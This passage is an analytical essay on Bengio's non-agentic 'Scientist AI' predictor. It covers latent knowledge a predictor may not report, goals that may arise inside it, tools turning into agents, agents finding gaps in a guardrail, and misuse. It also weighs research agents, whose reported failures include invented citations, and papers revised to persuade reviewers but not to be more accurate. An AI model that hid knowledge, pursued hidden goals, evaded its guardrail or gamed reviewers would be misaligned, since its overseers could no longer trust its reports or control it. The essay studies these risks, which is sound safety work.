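Readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small can rely on a simpler argument. If training eventually makes the predictor's answers match the posterior, the system will be as safe as the posterior. This argument depends on the last claim in the table and the earlier argument about accuracy, but not on the bound. In practice, every predictor's training is incomplete, and the bound is meant to cover that case.

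### Information that a predictor doesn't report

A predictor's answers may not reflect all the information inside it. Suppose a predictor has learned to recognise signs that someone fabricated a trial's data. It might use those signs to predict, correctly, that other laboratories will fail to repeat the result, but give a low probability when a scientist asks whether the data are fabricated. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out of a system "eliciting latent knowledge".

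Bengio and colleagues partly address this with a design that lets scientists ask whether the fabrication actually happened and penalises inconsistent probabilities. If the predictor expects the replication to fail, it should have to give some probability to a reason for the failure.

They concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network may contain information that it can't express in words. They argue that their bound doesn't require a full solution, since hidden information could cause serious harm only by producing a coordinated pattern of errors. This is a reasonable argument about disasters, but it won't help a scientist who is about to base research on a fabricated trial.

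### Goals that arise inside a predictor

A network might also develop goals even though nobody rewarded it for having any. An online discussion, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, presents the argument that consequentialists, systems that choose what to do by its consequences, are good at many different tasks. The model that best predicts varied data might therefore be one. A critic in the discussion replies that the argument assumes an agent locked in a box and told to make predictions, whereas developers build predictors by fitting them to past observations.

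The critic is right about how developers build predictors, but we can't infer from this what a very capable one would contain. To predict what people will do, a network has to model their goals, and it might use some of the same computations to produce its own answers. Contextualization is meant to reduce this risk by having the network explain human goals rather than imitate them.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter, because they must form the same rare pattern whether a hidden goal or an ordinary mistake causes them. But this argument depends on $C_{\text{bad}}$. If training could reach a given accuracy more easily with networks that have goals, it might produce them far more often than chance would, without ever rewarding an effect on the world. Consequence invariance removes the direct incentive to develop goals but can't rule out this indirect one.

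The paper suggests testing for the problem by defining a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour, then checking whether the quantities that guide training, such as its gradients, predict which networks show that behaviour. If they do, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large. Even without such a test, goals seem likely to arise less often in this kind of training than in training that rewards a system for succeeding at long projects, because rewarding that success directly selects for the ability to bring about outcomes.

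### Is it the model or its use that is non-agentic?

A program that rates chess moves by quality is only a classifier, but anyone who always plays its highest-rated move has turned it into a chess player. Some critics conclude that "non-agentic" describes how people use a system more than what the system is.

An agent's outputs depend on what it expects people to do with them. If it wants a laboratory to run a certain experiment and expects the staff to distrust its advice, it has a reason to change the advice. A predictor that works as intended would give the same probability whether or not the staff trusted it, except where the answer itself affects the outcome. Its predictions are therefore not chosen to influence the scientists who use them.

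This difference is real, but it protects people less when they ask for plans. If they ask only for the plan most likely to cure a disease, an honest answer could include terrible steps. To prevent this, they would have to state their other requirements or check each step.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft posted online, points out that no theorem about training can stop people from adding software that turns the predictor into an agent. It describes preventing this as a matter of governance. Bengio and colleagues accept much of this, and their safety argument doesn't cover predictors with such software added. "Non-agentic" is therefore a useful description of the predictor, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about a product until they know what else the product contains.

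### Can anyone build it in time?

Retraining an existing language model is much cheaper than training the full predictor from scratch. But according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), an interview and summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retraining loses the mathematical guarantees. The first guardrails, if built this way, may still be useful, but users shouldn't assume that the guarantees apply to them.

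According to the same summary, a predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, while LawZero hopes to raise hundreds of millions with help from governments. Bengio replies that the design can reuse most of the leading companies' methods and data, and that the stakes justify trying several approaches even if none is certain to work. His reply is a good argument for funding the research, but it doesn't make the system more likely to be built before more capable agents are.

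A safe predictor might also fail to make the world safer. Commenting on the interview, Michael Dickens predicts that a few careful people would ask a Scientist AI whether their plan for building superintelligence was safe, while many others would just ask how to build it. He thinks the approach would be more promising if governments first banned the dangerous alternatives. Bengio also thinks technical safety isn't enough without international agreements.

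### Honest mistakes and missing data

LawZero says its safety case isn't an absolute guarantee. The case doesn't cover mistakes that involve no hidden goal, and these could still do a lot of damage if many people relied on the same predictor. Suppose 200 laboratories are considering a promising compound, and each uses a separate tool with an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. Some of them will almost certainly test the compound. If all 200 use the same predictor, there is a 10% chance that none of them will. The mistake may then never be discovered, because nobody runs the test that would reveal it.

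Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make mistakes. He proposes that the system estimate how reliable each answer is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. As with any warning about unfamiliar cases, someone has to test how many mistakes this catches.

Missing data can also lead to harm, because the bound defines danger using the posterior's own estimate of harm, which can only reflect the available evidence. Suppose a new material slowly gives off a toxic dust, and nothing in the data suggests this. An exact posterior would give the harm a low probability, the guardrail would allow the recommendation to use the material, and the predictor would still count as safe. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a related objection to an earlier harm bound from Bengio's group, that it holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers. For a system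 that answers questions about everything, checking that condition may be about as hard as checking that the system is safe.

Withholding an answer can also cause harm. A hospital that asks whether a batch of medicine is contaminated might use the batch if it gets no reply. The guardrail analysis assumes that withholding is the cautious choice and leaves other situations for separate analysis.

The argument also does not cover deliberate tampering with the training data. Contextualization partly protects against planted claims, but less so if an attacker can plant false measurements or corrupt the software that labels the data.

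### Deliberate misuse

An honest predictor would also give accurate answers to people who want to cause harm. Predictions that help a chemist avoid dangerous compounds could help someone else find them, and a more accurate predictor would help both of them more. Bengio says in the 80,000 Hours interview that his guarantee covers what an AI does of its own accord, not what bad people do with it. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power may be even more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control.

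The guardrail could block some of these requests if its designers count misuse among the harms it should prevent. It would have to base this on the question and its context, and a careful person could split a harmful project into questions that each look harmless. The operator could limit access to sensitive subjects, check who is asking and look for suspicious patterns across many questions.

These measures work only while the operator controls the system. Anyone with a copy of the trained model could run it without the guardrail. Publishing the model would let outside scientists test its predictions properly, but the operator could never take it back.

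## Does research need agents rather than predictors?

Even if LawZero builds a safe and accurate predictor, scientists may prefer agents, which can search the literature, write code, run an experiment, notice when it fails and fix it. A predictor can only estimate how each of these steps will turn out.

### The case for agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky and others, gives speed as one of two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. By Amdahl's law, a person who approves every step limits how fast the whole process can go, so there is always pressure to remove the person.

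Having a person approve each step slows research more when the steps are short. An agent that analyses data in 500 steps of 30 seconds each would finish in about four hours, but if a scientist spent two minutes approving each step, the work would take about 21 hours. In a series of 20 week-long cell experiments, ten minutes of approval per experiment would add just over three hours to 20 weeks. Agents therefore save far more time in computing and mathematics than in a biology laboratory.

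Gwern's other reason is that agents should learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, how long to work on a problem and which software to use. Suppose a toxicologist has 1,000 increasing doses of a drug and wants to find the lowest toxic one. She needs to test nearly every dose if she has to choose all her tests in advance, but if she can see each result before choosing the next dose, she can start in the middle, rule out half the remaining doses each time and finish in ten tests.

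This gain is real, but it doesn't require a system with its own goals. The toxicologist can choose the doses herself or write a few lines of code to choose them. Many of Gwern's examples, such as a network that concentrates on the most relevant part of its input, are similar. They show that fixed procedures waste effort, which is a much weaker claim than that a research system must be free to act in the world.

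Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The reason is that an agent can always choose to only answer questions. But the proof compares the best possible systems, and a laboratory has to use whatever training actually produces. An agent that can give an honest probability may still have an incentive to give a different one.

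### Separating knowledge from action

Bengio replies that the predictor can stay neutral while people, or code that anyone can audit, decide what to do. An old objection is that a system that can't experiment will learn less. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this confuses making the best prediction from existing data with working out which new data to collect. A good predictor can help choose new data by estimating information gain, and somebody else can run the experiment.

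Bengio also thinks a predictor could learn practical skills from records of what happened when people or other AI systems acted, without any reward for the outcomes. This seems possible, but those records may not include the mistakes a new system would make. He accepts that the predictor would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to absorb new results fully, but points out that today's AI systems have much the same problem.

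### Turning the predictor into an agent

In the same interview, Bengio described a more ambitious next step in his programme after the guardrail, a capable agent built on the predictor. In the simplest version, code would list possible actions and query the predictor for each one's chance of achieving the user's goal and chance of causing harm. Suppose action A has a 40% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of harm, while action B has a 60% chance of success and a 5% chance of harm. Code that allows at most a 1% chance of harm would choose A, wait for the result and query the predictor again.

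The whole system is then an agent, but part of the distinction between agents and predictors remains. People can read and change the goal and the limit on harm in the code. The predictor's estimates should also stay the same whatever the goal is. Developers could test this by asking the predictor about the same action on behalf of users with opposite goals. For example, if the estimated chance of an explosion falls when the user wants to go ahead, the predictor isn't neutral.

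Limiting a system to answering questions doesn't guarantee that it will remain a tool. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the tool is itself an especially useful resource for its owner, so the best plan may be to let it act. If a laboratory asks for the cheapest way to improve a reaction, the correct answer might be to connect the system to the lab's robots and leave it running overnight.

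Choosing among many predictions also magnifies their errors. Suppose the code considers 1,000 plans, each with a 30% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to have about a 46% chance. Similarly, a search for effective plans can turn up one that looks safe only because the predictor underestimated its risk.

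Bengio warns that a separately trained agent could find gaps in the guardrail, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's safety training. He proposes using one network both to choose actions and to estimate their harm, and avoiding training it hard on actions whose harm it can't estimate reliably. He said in the interview that the agent would have the same kind of guarantee as the predictor, but the safety argument he and his colleagues published doesn't cover such agents. The claim still needs its own argument and a demonstration.

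### What research agents have done

The AI Scientist, a system developed by Sakana AI and university researchers, carries out the whole research cycle in machine learning, from proposing an idea to writing and running the code, then writing and reviewing a paper. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), the developers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Only one scored above the acceptance threshold. People had picked the most promising work at each stage, so the result doesn't show what the system can do alone. Its common failures include experimental errors and invented citations.

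A stricter test would give an agent the research question from an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to judge the agent's answer. The agent could write and run all the code correctly and still have the authors reject its conclusion. A few such cases couldn't establish a success rate, and authors who had already worked out their own answers might be hard to persuade.

Agents have produced far more in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and that an average solution took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning with its publicly available models. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the total comes to about 32 hours for each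 group of results. That is still very little time for these problems, many of which experts had failed to solve for decades.

OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating this claim as unverified until other people can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error that also affected the other two. It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

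These results are good evidence that a system can do valuable research over many steps without a person approving each one. They are weaker evidence that research needs systems that act on the world, because proving a theorem doesn't require such action.

### What a machine can check

Mathematics suits agents partly because proofs can be easy to check. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer verify that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so an agent can try many arguments and keep those that pass. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to translate and verify it, according to Mint. By late November, about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica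 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

A proof can pass this check without proving what people think it proves. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes code didn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

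A later result has led to a more serious dispute. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. Proving this is one part of another famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit argues that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes.

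Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or important. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that an OpenAI manager announced in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts and considered only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In December, Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reported that outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, had noticed that one of the company's proofs solved a harder problem than the one it had set.

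Biologists have no equivalent of Lean for checking results. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology after 21 hours. The agents had found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme, which Anthropic compared to the patterns that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) quotes a biologist's widely shared reply that finding such patterns is often the easy part. It takes longer to find out what the enzyme system does and whether anyone can use it.

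MIT Technology Review reported that critics also pointed to earlier research and suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. If the agents built on that research, the 21-hour figure excludes much of the work behind the discovery.

### Where a predictor would help an agent

A calibrated predictor would help an agent most when ideas are easy to produce but expensive to test. If OpenAI's 4,000 problems had been biological hypotheses, 372 of them true, and each test had cost $10,000, testing them all would have cost $40 million, or about $108,000 per true hypothesis. A predictor that passed 90% of the true hypotheses and 5% of the false ones would have cut the number of tests to 516 and the cost to about $15,000 per true hypothesis found. If the hypotheses had been proofs that Lean could check, the same predictor would have saved only some computing time.

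Some agents already contain predictors. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer predicts whether a conference will accept a paper. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, is 69%, similar to the 66% found for human reviewers. But if only one paper in ten is good, and the reviewer correctly judges 69% of both good and bad papers, only about 20% of the papers it passes will be good. Because it predicts what reviewers will think, an agent that revised its papers until they passed might also make them more persuasive without making them more accurate.

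A predictor could also help an agent's users decide what to check first, for example by giving mathematicians a calibrated probability that each proof is right. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. At least five were probably correct, but experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. More than half of the main results in the October release still had no Lean version in late November.

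### Can AI invent a new kind of theory?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't arrive at new axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises his position paper. Zahavy accepts that models can find patterns, work out what follows from given assumptions, and choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. But he thinks they can't propose a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

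Zahavy's example is Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity. AI models learn by reducing their errors, but Newton's theory made very few. The one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, could be explained by an unseen planet. Einstein instead imagined a person in free fall, who wouldn't feel gravity. Zahavy thinks this kind of insight depends on physical experience, which language models lack. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds where they can intervene, for example by cutting a lift cable.

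One reply is that Newton's theory had problems besides failed predictions. It implied that gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicted with Einstein's special relativity. It also didn't explain why the mass that resists a push should equal the mass that gravity pulls on. A system trained to remove inconsistencies and prefer short explanations could in principle detect both problems. Einstein also only imagined the fall, so the example doesn't show that a body is necessary.

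This reply matters for predictors that generate theories. Scientist AI's training would penalise inconsistency and unnecessary length as well as poor fit, so it would provide some of the signal that Zahavy considers missing. But scoring a theory is much easier than finding it. If a new theory takes 100 bits to write down and nothing indicates which bits are right, a random guess has about one chance in $10^{30}$ of being correct. The explainer would have to identify promising half-formed ideas, and nobody has tested whether it could.

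Zahavy's argument doesn't favour agents either. He says the AI Scientist only recombines existing concepts, and the simulated worlds he proposes wouldn't require a system to act in the real one. OpenAI's proofs don't refute him, because they mostly work out what follows from accepted axioms. A more direct test would be to train a system only on text written before a major new theory and see whether it proposes that theory. Even if Zahavy is right, most research projects don't need new axioms.

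### Comparing the two approaches

| | Predictor, with people acting on its answers | Agent | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slower when there are many short steps | Faster for code and proofs | A trial of both on the same laboratory problems |
| Cost | More of scientists' time during the work | More computing, and more checking afterwards | Full costs, including failed attempts |
| Checking | Scientists can compare each probability with the outcome | Cheap only where a machine can check the result | Error rates for results that no machine has checked |
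| Accountability | A person approves each action | Depends on what the developer records and publishes | How often human approval catches mistakes |
| Safety | Honest mistakes and misuse remain | Unwanted goals could also lead directly to actions | Tests of a trained Scientist AI |

Accountability depends partly on choices that developers could easily change. OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for only ten groups of results and didn't publish the prompts. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended releasing the prompts and the reasoning, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. For biomedical research, Zitnik and colleagues suggest having scientists choose the experiments and AI keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

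As with self-driving laboratories, the risk depends on what the agent can do. Experiments that take weeks are where removing people saves the least time and where an agent controlling equipment could cause physical harm. A laboratory could therefore let an agent write the analysis code and have a scientist approve each experiment, with very little delay.
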